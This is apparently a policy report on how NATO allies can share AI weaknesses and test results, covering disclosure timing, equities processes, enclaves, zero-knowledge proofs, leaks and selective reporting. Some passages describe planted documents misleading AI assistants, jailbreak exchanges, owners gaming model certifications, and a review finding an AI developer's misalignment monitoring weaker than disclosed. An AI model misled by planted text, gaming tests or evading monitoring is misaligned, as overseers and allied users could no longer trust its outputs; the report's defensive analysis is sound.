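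| Whom the finder tells | If an enemy has a 10% yearly chance of finding the weakness itself | If that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so no user takes precautions | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| The four other users | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| All 31 other NATO members | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Telling only the other users is safest in both columns. Telling the whole alliance is worse than silence if the enemy is unlikely to find the weakness independently, but better than silence if the enemy probably will. The calculation assumes that every recipient gets the full finding. Protective advice alone helps an enemy less, so the finder can send it to more countries.

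AI is probably pushing allies towards the second column. *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (InternetUA, 2026) quotes Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber, as saying that attackers once took as long as years to use a newly discovered software flaw, and that this could shrink to hours or minutes. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NATO's defenders use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. An enemy with similar tools may well find the same weaknesses.

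By default, the finder should send protective advice to exposed allies as soon as the red team confirms the weakness, and hold back the details until there is a fix. It should share the details earlier if the advice makes no sense without them, as with the striped sheet, or if there are signs that an enemy is already using the attack.

### When a government would rather keep the weakness

Norway's intelligence service may not want anyone to fix the weakness. If an enemy's assistant runs on the same openly released model, or on one with a similar flaw, Norway could use a planted document against it. Once the supplier releases a corrected version, the enemy can download it too. But as long as Norway stays silent, its own and its allies' analysts remain exposed to the same attack.

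The United States and Britain have published how they decide whether to disclose software flaws. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a 2017 charter, covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. Its primary aim is to protect the public's interest in cybersecurity through disclosure. A board of members from agencies including the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department votes on each flaw. If it votes to disclose, the government tells the vendor within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

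The board weighs the effect on international partnerships as well as the needs of defence, intelligence and business. Wiley Connect's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* reports that the board must reconsider every decision to withhold a flaw each year, or sooner if circumstances change.

In Britain, the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ runs the equities process. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds, because keeping one secret sometimes serves national security better. *The Equities Process*, published by IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance powers, recognises that flaws can harm allies' systems as well as British ones. A technical panel, a GCHQ board and an oversight committee make the decisions. They review each one within 12 months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber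 threats from global community*. Canada's signals-intelligence agency, CSE, also reviews each flaw it keeps secret at least every 12 months.

If a government keeps an AI weakness secret, reviewing that decision once a year is too slow, because a supplier that updates its software every six weeks would release eight or nine versions in that time. The weakness might disappear in the second version, or the number of allies using the model might double. The government should review the decision whenever the model changes or another ally adopts it.

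Sharing a flaw with an ally can also make disclosure to the supplier less likely. SecurityWeek reports that the American and British processes each exempt flaws shared by the other country. If Britain passed an AI weakness to the United States, the American board would not consider whether to tell the supplier. This lets Britain keep control of its information, but Norway, which may use the same model, has no vote in either process.

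Both processes have critics. A former official who ran the American one under President Obama wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the charter is only an agreement among agencies and lacks the legal weight of an executive order. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which speaks for technology companies, complains in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that Britain's decision-makers come almost entirely from the intelligence community. Such officials may underestimate the harm of leaving flaws open because their job is to exploit them.

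It is unclear from the published accounts how either process treats AI. The American charter covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", which could easily include an assistant's vulnerability to being misled by a planted document. An image recogniser's blind spot for striped sheets is less obviously a flaw of this kind, and a defence ministry might file it as a test result without sending it to any board.

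Allies could limit the damage by agreeing that a government may keep a weakness secret from the supplier but must send protective advice to any ally it knows to be exposed. Without giving a reason, Norway could advise Denmark to have a person read the original reports. If even that advice would reveal too much, a minister should have to approve withholding it and accept responsibility for the risk to allied troops.

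Allies that run their own copies of an open model might also fix those copies privately and leave the public version unfixed. They could then still exploit the weakness against an enemy running the public version, but civilians who use that version would remain exposed, and an enemy that stole a fixed copy could compare the two and find the flaw.

### Channels that already exist

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that computer-security teams use to show how widely a recipient may share information. FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains it. Red information stays with the individual recipients. Amber information may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know, and a stricter amber label excludes the clients. Green information may circulate within a community, and clear information may go to anyone.

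The labels are quick to use, and most cybersecurity staff already know them. But they have no legal force, do not name the countries allowed to receive the information, and do not replace classification. Norway could mark unclassified advice amber when sending it to a supplier, but the classified finding on which the advice is based would need a releasability marking.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes types of attack on AI, with defences and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 organisations, including Microsoft, Siemens and several banks, that helped develop or update more than 45 techniques, 10 defences and 20 case studies in the catalogue's latest phase of growth. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and lets users filter attacks by maturity. Because ATLAS is public, it suits the last step of disclosure,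 when Norway publishes a general lesson.

In October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies, MITRE launched a more restricted scheme for sharing individual cases (MITRE, 2024). Anyone may report an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE then considers the sender's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports. The reports use a version of STIX, a standard format for describing cyber threats (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024). Allies could use the same format on a classified network without sending MITRE anything.

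NATO's exploratory team on AI security had more ambitious aims, including sharing protected data on threats and vulnerabilities and developing red-team exercises. Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* reports that more than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the proposals for this team and a second one on AI adoption. Exploratory teams last only a year but can become three-year research groups. The current NATO research group on AI assurance and security may be continuing this work.

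The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies building the most advanced AI models, comes closest to a working exchange of unfixed weaknesses. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety and security, such as improving defences and testing models. Members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

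| Channel | Who takes part | Main rule | Published figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | Any organisation | The sender's colour limits onward sharing | None; it is a label, with no central record |
| ATLAS catalogue | 16 named contributors in the latest phase; anyone can read it | Contents are public | More than 45 techniques and 20 case studies added or updated |
| ATLAS incident sharing | Anyone can submit; a trusted group receives | MITRE removes identities | No count of reports found |
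| NATO exploratory team | Countries that chose to join | One year of research | No count of shared findings found |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Use only for safety and security | Reports successful sharing but gives no count |

The Forum's agreement is a useful model for allies because it limits what recipients may do with a weakness. An alliance could adopt a similar clause letting members use a shared finding to protect their own systems, but not to attack anyone else's without the finder's consent. Agreement was easier for the Forum in one respect, because its members do not run armed forces that might want to keep a weakness for an attack.

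The Forum is exploring how to share with governments, but for now an ally can't rely on it for warnings. The nine permitted uses do not include warning a customer, so a company that learned of a flaw through the Forum might fix its model without being free to tell NATO why.

### Suppliers and NATO's Maven system

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, connects command systems across NATO. It was fully operational in technical terms by 22 June 2026 and has security approval to run on NATO's classified network. NATO (2026) reports that the platform supports any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and that more will follow.

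A weakness in such a system may involve several suppliers. If Norway finds that a planted document misleads Maven, the fault could lie in the model, in the way the platform passes documents to it, or in NATO's own settings. Each company may reasonably believe that another should fix it. NATO's contracts should name one office to receive every finding and send it to all the companies that might be responsible. NCIA would be a natural choice because it delivered the system.

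The existing channels do not reach all of these companies. Of the two named model suppliers, Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and Mistral does not, so a flaw that Anthropic reported there might reach Meta but not Mistral. NATO would then have to warn Mistral itself, which it could do only if someone had told it about the flaw.

If a platform accepts several models and Norway finds a serious weakness in one, NATO may be able to switch to another while the supplier works on a fix. But the competition results suggest that the same attack could work on the replacement, especially if that model is less robust. NATO should run the attack on the replacement before switching, and keep at least one alternative tested and ready.

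The supplier has its own reasons to hesitate before reporting a flaw. It may sell the same model to banks and hospitals, and could feel obliged to warn them before NATO has protected itself. It may also fear losing the contract if it admits the flaw. The Forum warns that companies share less when sharing creates other duties, so NATO should penalise concealment but not treat a prompt, voluntary warning as a breach of contract.

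Even a willing supplier may be unable to help quickly. Its engineers may lack clearance to see the documents that caused the failure, and they can't send an update directly to a classified network. The red team could rebuild the attack using invented documents that contain no secrets, so that the engineers can study it at their own offices. NATO would then bring in the corrected model and test it before use.

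Some suppliers will also find weaknesses. OpenAI's work with NATO includes using its models to look for software flaws, according to InternetUA. A company that does this may have a list of weaknesses in the alliance's defences, including some in its competitors' products. The contract should settle who owns the list, who may read it and when the company must delete it.

The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reports that, at a conference with suppliers in November 2026, Ellermann-Kingombe called for realistic exercises in information-sharing. NATO could begin with an invented flaw in one of Maven's models. It would give the finding to a single national red team on a Friday evening and measure how long it takes for every headquarters using that model to receive advice it can follow.

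## Proving a result without handing over the model or the test data

An ally that receives a test score usually has to trust the model's owner. Suppose the fictional army tells Denmark that an update has raised its vehicle recogniser's success rate in smoke from 61% to 85%. Denmark could check this with its own smoke footage, but the army doesn't want to hand over the model, and giving the army the footage would reveal where Danish cameras fly and how clear their images are.

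### Four ways to arrange the test

The army can run the test itself and send Denmark the result. This exposes neither side's secrets, but Denmark can't tell whether the army chose easy footage.

Denmark could instead send its footage to the army, which might then train the model on it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a dishonest owner who knew the test beforehand could certify a model as more than 99% accurate even though it scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

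In a third arrangement, the army brings the model to a Danish site, perhaps under an agreement on reciprocal use of test sites. Ukrainian forces did something similar in 2025, when they received AI models through JATEC, a joint NATO-Ukrainian centre in Poland, to test on real-world data, including for accuracy in identifying targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports this in *AI solutions against Shahed drones, a ‘drone wall’, and autonomous defence systems* (2026) but gives no scores.

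Finally, both countries can put their material into a sealed computing environment, run by a third party, that releases only the score.

| Arrangement | What the owner sees | What the ally sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner tests and reports | Everything | The report | The owner may choose an easy test |
| Ally sends its test to the owner | The ally's footage | The result | The owner can tune the model to the test |
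| Owner brings the model to the ally's site | The result | Every output, and possibly the model | The ally may copy the model |
| Both use a sealed environment | The score | The score | Both have to trust whoever built it |

### A sealed test inside an enclave

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the enclave's memory is encrypted, so even the operating system can't read it. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote user can check the signature before sending any secrets. Each check includes a new challenge, so nobody can reuse an old answer.

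Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test language models. For the army and Denmark, their procedure would work like this:

1. Both countries inspect the enclave's basic software, which is public.
2. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key and signs a statement that the key belongs to that software.
3. Each country checks the statement and encrypts its material for the enclave. The army sends the model, and Denmark sends its footage and scoring program.
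4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. It signs a record that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, the footage and the scoring program, and adds the record to a log.

The army never sees the footage, Denmark never sees the model, and the company that owns the computer sees neither. The army should still ask to read the scoring program, because someone could write it to hide details of the model in the digits of the score.

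The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to fit in the enclave, where it processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). Generating 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and four minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the GPU.

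Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. The enclave only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, although in mid-2025 one model could not be split across several of these GPUs. A vehicle recogniser small enough to run on a drone should be much easier to test this way than a large language model.

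Compression also lowered the score. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge exam in the enclave, while the uncompressed version answered 58.9% correctly on the GPU. If the army compressed its recogniser for the test, Denmark would have a verified score for a different version from the one in use. The enclave can certify that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two perform equally well.

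Both countries also have to trust the company that makes the enclave's hardware, which was Amazon for the prototype. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The partners could repeat the test on hardware from different makers. This would make a score harder to forge, but a flaw in any one machine would put the model and footage at risk. They could also keep the machine in a guarded building, so a spy would have to get past both the guards and the chip's protections.

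### Computing on split numbers

With secret sharing, allies don't have to trust one chip. Suppose Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands each run 300 trials of the same boat detector and want to know the total number of boats missed, but none wants to reveal its own count. Each country splits its count into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. It then keeps one piece and sends one to each partner.

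| | Denmark holds | Norway holds | Netherlands holds | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark's count | 412 | 87 | 504 | 3 |
| Norway's count | 230 | 951 | 824 | 5 |
| Netherlands' count | 666 | 118 | 223 | 7 |
| Total announced | 308 | 156 | 551 | **15** |

Each country adds the three pieces it holds and announces only the last three digits of the total. The announced numbers add up to 1,015, and the last three digits of that sum show that the detector missed 15 boats in 900 trials. No one can learn anything about a country's count from a single piece of it.

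A method that reveals only the total lets three allies pool their failure counts, but it doesn't stop a country from entering 2 when the true count is 7. Any two of the countries can also combine their counts and subtract them from the total to find the third's, so the method protects members better in a larger group.

Secret sharing can also run a whole model. The army would split the model's parameters between two computers, and Denmark would split its footage between them. Each computer can add the pieces it holds by itself, but the two have to exchange messages to multiply secret numbers, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for each answer. Secret sharing is therefore much more practical for counts and small models than for large ones. The basic form gives the right answer only if everyone follows the procedure. Stronger forms can detect cheating during the calculation,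 but they require more computation and communication.

### Proving the score of a committed model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The army could use one to show that its model reached a stated score, but it first has to fix which model it means with a commitment. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can see the model inside, and the army can't later swap it for another.

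The army first publishes its commitment. Denmark then sends the test footage, and the army returns a score with a proof that the committed model reached it on that footage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that anyone can check such a proof without matching the prover's GPUs, so Denmark does not need powerful computers.

The army must commit to its model before it sees the footage. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to model owners who knew the test in advance. They propose fixing this with test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

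In this basic form, the proof hides the model but the army sees the footage, so Denmark needs fresh footage for the next test. An enclave can keep both secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore a better choice for an ally that has plenty of unclassified test material or doesn't trust any chip maker.

Proofs are no longer limited to tiny models. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites one system that takes under 15 minutes to produce a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Another system needs about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. If each question in a 1,000-question test needed its own proof, one machine would take about seven hours at the smaller model's speed and up to ten days at the larger one's.

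*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes another tool, which proves that a benchmark score was calculated correctly on a stated dataset without revealing the model's outputs. Denmark would presumably also need proof that the outputs came from the committed model.

*Confidential Guardian* (2025) presents a proof that checks whether a committed model's confidence matches its accuracy, and alerts the auditor if the mismatch exceeds a public threshold. This could help a NATO commander choose between contradictory reports from two allied models.

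Gong and colleagues point out that a valid proof does not show how much computing the owner did, so it can't confirm that a supplier runs a model as large as advertised. More importantly for a weapon, the proof covers only a calculation on stored images. It can't show that Denmark labelled the vehicles correctly, that the smoke resembled battlefield smoke, or that a tired crew would respond to an alarm. Enclaves and secret sharing have the same limits.

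### Checking the model in the field

A proven score applies only to the exact model that was tested, so Denmark needs to know that the drones above its brigade run that model. Schnabl and colleagues designed a procedure in which an enclave will not load a model for use unless its fingerprint matches that of the tested model, and the enclave signs a record of every answer. They suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the car was running a properly audited model. Allied investigators could use them the same way after a friendly-fire incident.

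Fitting every drone with a suitable chip may be impractical. The army could instead let a Danish inspector compare fingerprints on randomly chosen drones. If one drone in ten carried a different model, an inspector who checked 20 drones would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would need an independent way to read the fingerprints, since a program supplied by the army could display the expected fingerprint regardless of which model was installed.

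A fingerprint also covers only the files used to compute it, so the partners should include the settings file and record the camera and other hardware separately. Every update changes the fingerprint, so Denmark needs a new proof each time.

### Why added noise does not hide a score

Differential privacy protects individual records by adding random noise to published statistics, so that changing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less the results reveal about any one record. Changing one trial changes a count of successes by at most one, so the army could protect the count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1/ε.

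Suppose the army does this for its earlier result of 61 vehicles recognised in 100 smoke trials, with ε set to 1. The noise will be between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, so the army might publish 63. A reader can't be sure whether the software recognised any particular vehicle, but an enemy still learns that smoke hides about four vehicles in ten. The method is designed to protect single records while keeping the overall figure useful.

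The same noise hides the score even less in a larger test. With 1,000 smoke trials, it would usually shift the success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. To shift the result of the 100-trial test by up to 25 points either way, the army would have to lower ε to about 0.12. An ally would then learn more from a plain statement that the score was between 50% and 74% than from the noisy figure.

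Differential privacy would work better for pooled incident statistics. If allies publish monthly counts of near misses, one extra report could reveal that a certain ship was at sea that month. Adding a little random noise to the counts would hide this.

### Limiting yes-or-no answers

A proof or an enclave can release a verdict instead of a score, for example that the software passed a 60% requirement. But verdicts still give away the score if Denmark may choose each threshold, as in the earlier smoke example. Its seven questions could be:

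| Is the score at least... | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50%? | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| 76%? | No | 50 to 75 |
| 63%? | No | 50 to 62 |
| 57%? | Yes | 57 to 62 |
| 60%? | Yes | 60 to 62 |
| 61%? | Yes | 61 or 62 |
| 62%? | No | 61 |

Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possible scores, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ scores. Six answers can distinguish only 64, but seven can distinguish 128, which is enough to cover the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. Three more answers would be enough to find the score to a tenth of a percentage point. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees that every answer is true.

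The partners should therefore fix the thresholds in the test agreement. If the only thresholds are 50%, 75% and 90%, Denmark can learn only which of four bands the score falls in, however often it asks about the same result. If the partners allow other questions, they should limit the total number for the whole group, because seven allies with one question each could combine their answers.

They also need to limit changes to the test. If Denmark could submit new footage whenever it liked, it could keep the threshold at 60% and find the recogniser's weak points by trying smoke, dust and snow in turn.

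The partners also need to count the owner's attempts. Suppose the recogniser's true success rate in smoke is 55%, and to pass it must recognise at least 60 vehicles in 100 fresh trials. It has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. If the army may try ten times with new footage and report only its best result, the chance rises to about 87%. The partners can prevent this by recording each test in a shared log before it starts, so that the army can't leave out failed attempts.

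### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine uses a simpler form of controlled access. Its defence ministry runs a platform called Avengers Labs, where companies train AI models for drones on real battlefield images. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds five million labelled frames of targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of the frames come from DELTA, Ukraine's combat system.

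Reuters (2026) reported on 12 March that Ukraine was opening its data to allies. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said a platform could safely train models without giving away sensitive data. Companies need a licence and must pass checks, including that their owners and managers have no ties to Russia and that the companies are not under sanctions or operating in occupied territory.

On 24 August 2026, Britain signed an agreement to use the platform. The agreement covers testing AI systems as well as training them, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that, a month later, British officials described the agreement as the first time Ukraine had opened its wartime data to another government. She notes that Ukraine had previously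 shared some training data with allies, but not access to the platform itself.

Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people who are still fighting. British companies work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset. The British defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data.

The model goes to whoever holds the data, as in the arrangement where the army takes its model to Denmark's site. The public descriptions mention no enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs, so the protection seems to depend on vetting, delay and access control. A company therefore has to trust Ukraine with its model. Ukraine also takes a risk, because a trained model can retain traces of the images it learned from. It is unclear what checks Ukraine makes before a company takes its model away.

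A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, serves Ukrainian companies. It runs on Palantir software and includes ordinary and thermal images of attack drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 companies were using it by June 2026, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

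NATO planned its own cloud system for Ukrainian battlefield data as part of the centre in Poland, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public confirmation that it has opened. In late 2025 Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, hoped it would open in January 2026. Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* reports that the equipment was ready, but NATO had no policy for accrediting the system as safe. The alliance also hired Google to provide the centre with a classified cloud cut off from the internet, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud*.

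In September 2026 Amazon's cloud service became the first approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members (Tucker, 2026, *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*). This is a separate project, and the approval covers only NATO Restricted, the lowest classification level (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*).

The ministry says a system trained on Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. This is the best public evidence that Ukraine's approach produces useful models, and the scale suggests that soldiers find the system useful. But the system's owner ran the test and reported the result, and the ministry's announcement does not include a false-alarm rate or separate results for smoke, snow or darkness.

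The British projects are at an earlier stage. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes pilots with three startups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One pilot uses Ukrainian data to help turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders, and in August it was about to start at a British defence site. The government has not published measured results, and nobody outside Ukraine has publicly tested whether the platform keeps its data secret.

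Avengers Labs could also become a shared test site. Ukraine would need to set aside frames that no company may use for training, run each ally's model on them and release only a band for each condition. Denmark and Norway would then have comparable results for their models without seeing the frames or each other's software.

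## How exchanges fail and how partners can tell

A proof or a sealed test can show that a score is true, but it can't stop a recipient from passing the score on, stop a government from ending the exchange, or reveal an incident that nobody reported. To catch these failures, partners have to keep records of the exchange itself.

### Leaks

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified American documents in a Discord chat group from 2022 until his arrest in April 2023. He maintained computer networks and had no need to read intelligence reports. At first he typed out extracts, and later he posted photographs of printed pages, which other people copied to larger sites. Some pages gave American estimates of when Ukraine would run out of missiles for its main air-defence systems, so an American airman exposed the weaknesses of Ukraine's forces. In November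 2024 a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Supervisors in his own unit had caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop exploring subjects outside his job. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some colleagues knew more and deliberately did not report all of it. Allies can't watch one another's offices, but each could agree to log who opens a shared test report and to investigate any reader who does not work with the system it covers.

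Enemy behaviour can also point to a leak. Suppose attackers used to approach the boat camera equally often in each of its five test conditions, and then six of the next eight arrive in one of those conditions, with the low sun behind them. If their habits had not changed, the chance of at least six doing so would be about one in 800. The attackers may have learned from experience, but the camera's owner should check who has had access to the full table.

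One of the Discord pages circulated with altered casualty figures. If someone altered a leaked test table, the army could not correct it in public without confirming the real numbers. Allies could privately compare their copy's fingerprint with the army's to check that they still had the genuine version.

### Political cut-offs

On 28 February 2025 the American and Ukrainian presidents quarrelled on camera at the White House. Five days later the director of the CIA confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. As part of the pause, the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it supplied through a US government programme. Washington lifted the pause on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

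Some of America's allies have since become more careful about what they send to Washington. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*, a July 2026 opinion piece by the consultant Tapio Vaskio, reports that Britain, Canada and Colombia may have stopped or limited sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because they considered American strikes on the boats illegal. In October 2025 the head of Dutch military intelligence publicly raised the possibility of the United States using shared intelligence to violate human rights or help Russia. But cooperation continues on other subjects. Vaskio writes that the CIA had recently warned European allies about possible limited Russian attacks on NATO countries.

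A partial limit is harder to notice than a complete pause. A partner may keep answering every request but leave out more detail on one subject, and the recipient can't easily tell whether the partner knows less or is withholding information. Allies could look for answers that become shorter or slower on one subject while the rest stay the same. They could also rehearse a pause by not using a partner's data for a week each year, to find out which of their own systems they could no longer check.

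### The 2026 dispute over American models

A defence treaty with the United States, which NATO members have and Ukraine lacks, does not guarantee access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily comply any other way. The company had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

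The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Mythos 5 became available again on 30 June to selected American government bodies and members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for people who defend computer systems. Fable 5 returned the next day with extra software to block misuse. An ally that had found a weakness in Fable 5 just before the order would have had to wait almost three weeks to check a fix. The safeguards had changed by then, so its earlier results would have applied to a different configuration.

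Washington had reason to act quickly. It said the models were essential to national security and worried that adversaries could exploit a jailbreak, although RUSI describes a disagreement over the flaw. If the flaw was as serious as officials feared, adversaries might have exploited it through any foreign account, and closing access until Anthropic strengthened the safeguards would have limited the danger.

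The broader American argument is that somebody has to control such powerful technology. The Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston* proposes the United States as its steward because the American constitutional order has constrained power for 250 years. That history may reassure Americans, but Denmark and Estonia would still have no vote on how the United States uses that control.

The United States also has more to teach. On 8 September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in Washington that American allies lacked "the resources that we do", as well as the same experience and scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) reports that his office is coaching NATO and Five Eyes partners. According to AInauten's news summary, *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI*, the office wants to help them avoid mistakes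 the Americans have already made. Allies would gain a lot from a frank account of those mistakes. But if the Americans provide most of the lessons, they may reasonably ask what they get in return.

The European objection is largely about who decides and on what grounds. Under an executive order published ten days before the June directive, the American government gets a voluntary preview of certain new models before any other trusted partner. RUSI points out that a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The European Union's AI Office can also evaluate models and demand information, but its powers are set out in a published law. An ally that loses access under secret criteria can't tell whether the cause is a real flaw, a dispute with the company or an unrelated quarrel.

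*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could initially run their own evaluations of Mythos. Within a week of the June order, more than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter against it, so the dispute is not simply between Americans and Europeans.

The two sides had already begun to disagree about military AI more generally. According to the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn (ICDS, 2026), Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with principles the allies had agreed on. In its view, competition with China has now led the United States to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. This disagreement could leave gaps in test reports even if nobody hides anything.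 If the American buyer of a drone does not need to know how well an operator can follow the software's reasoning, its testers may never measure it, and a European ally that does need to know will find that field of the report blank.

ICDS wants Europeans to be able to use AI in defence without the United States. RUSI reports that British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, have announced plans for a sovereign frontier model. Building separate models would protect allies from another cut-off but leave them with fewer test results to pool.

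American companies still work with NATO. By November, Tucker reports, OpenAI had given the alliance access to its most advanced AI for cybersecurity. But Washington could presumably stop that access too, with the same kind of order it sent to Anthropic.

### Reports that leave out the bad parts

A partner can keep sending reports and still mislead by choosing what goes into them. The clearest recent example is a civilian case in which the missing material concerned a company's safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed a fuller internal version.

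*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that Anthropic's models would pursue aims the company did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had said. But after seeing examples omitted from the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal report, however, so they could not have found a problem that Anthropic had left out of both versions.

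A second assessment was harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Armed forces have a similar reason for withholding test data, and it can be sincere.

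The public and private versions also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Less than two" was true of that number, but "about two" would have told readers more. Performance bands can mislead allies in the same way.

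METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a useful safeguard that METR had negotiated, the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Allies could adopt the same rule. If Denmark may see only the short version of a smoke report, a Dutch reviewer with access to the full version could tell the Danes whether the short version is fair and whether that judgement depends on something they cannot see.

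An ally without such a reviewer can still compare what the testers planned with what they reported. If the plan listed five conditions and the report covers four, the ally should ask about the fifth. It should also question a summary worded with more certainty than the confidence intervals allow.

### Why silence pays

An ally can also free-ride, taking every report it receives and filing none of its own. In an invented example, five allies each have one AI incident a year. An ally that files a report loses three points, for staff time, embarrassment and the risk of a leak, and each of the other four gains two points.

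| Situation | Yearly score of an ally that files | Yearly score of an ally that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| All five file | 5 | – |
| Four file and one does not | 3 | 8 |
| Nobody files | – | 0 |

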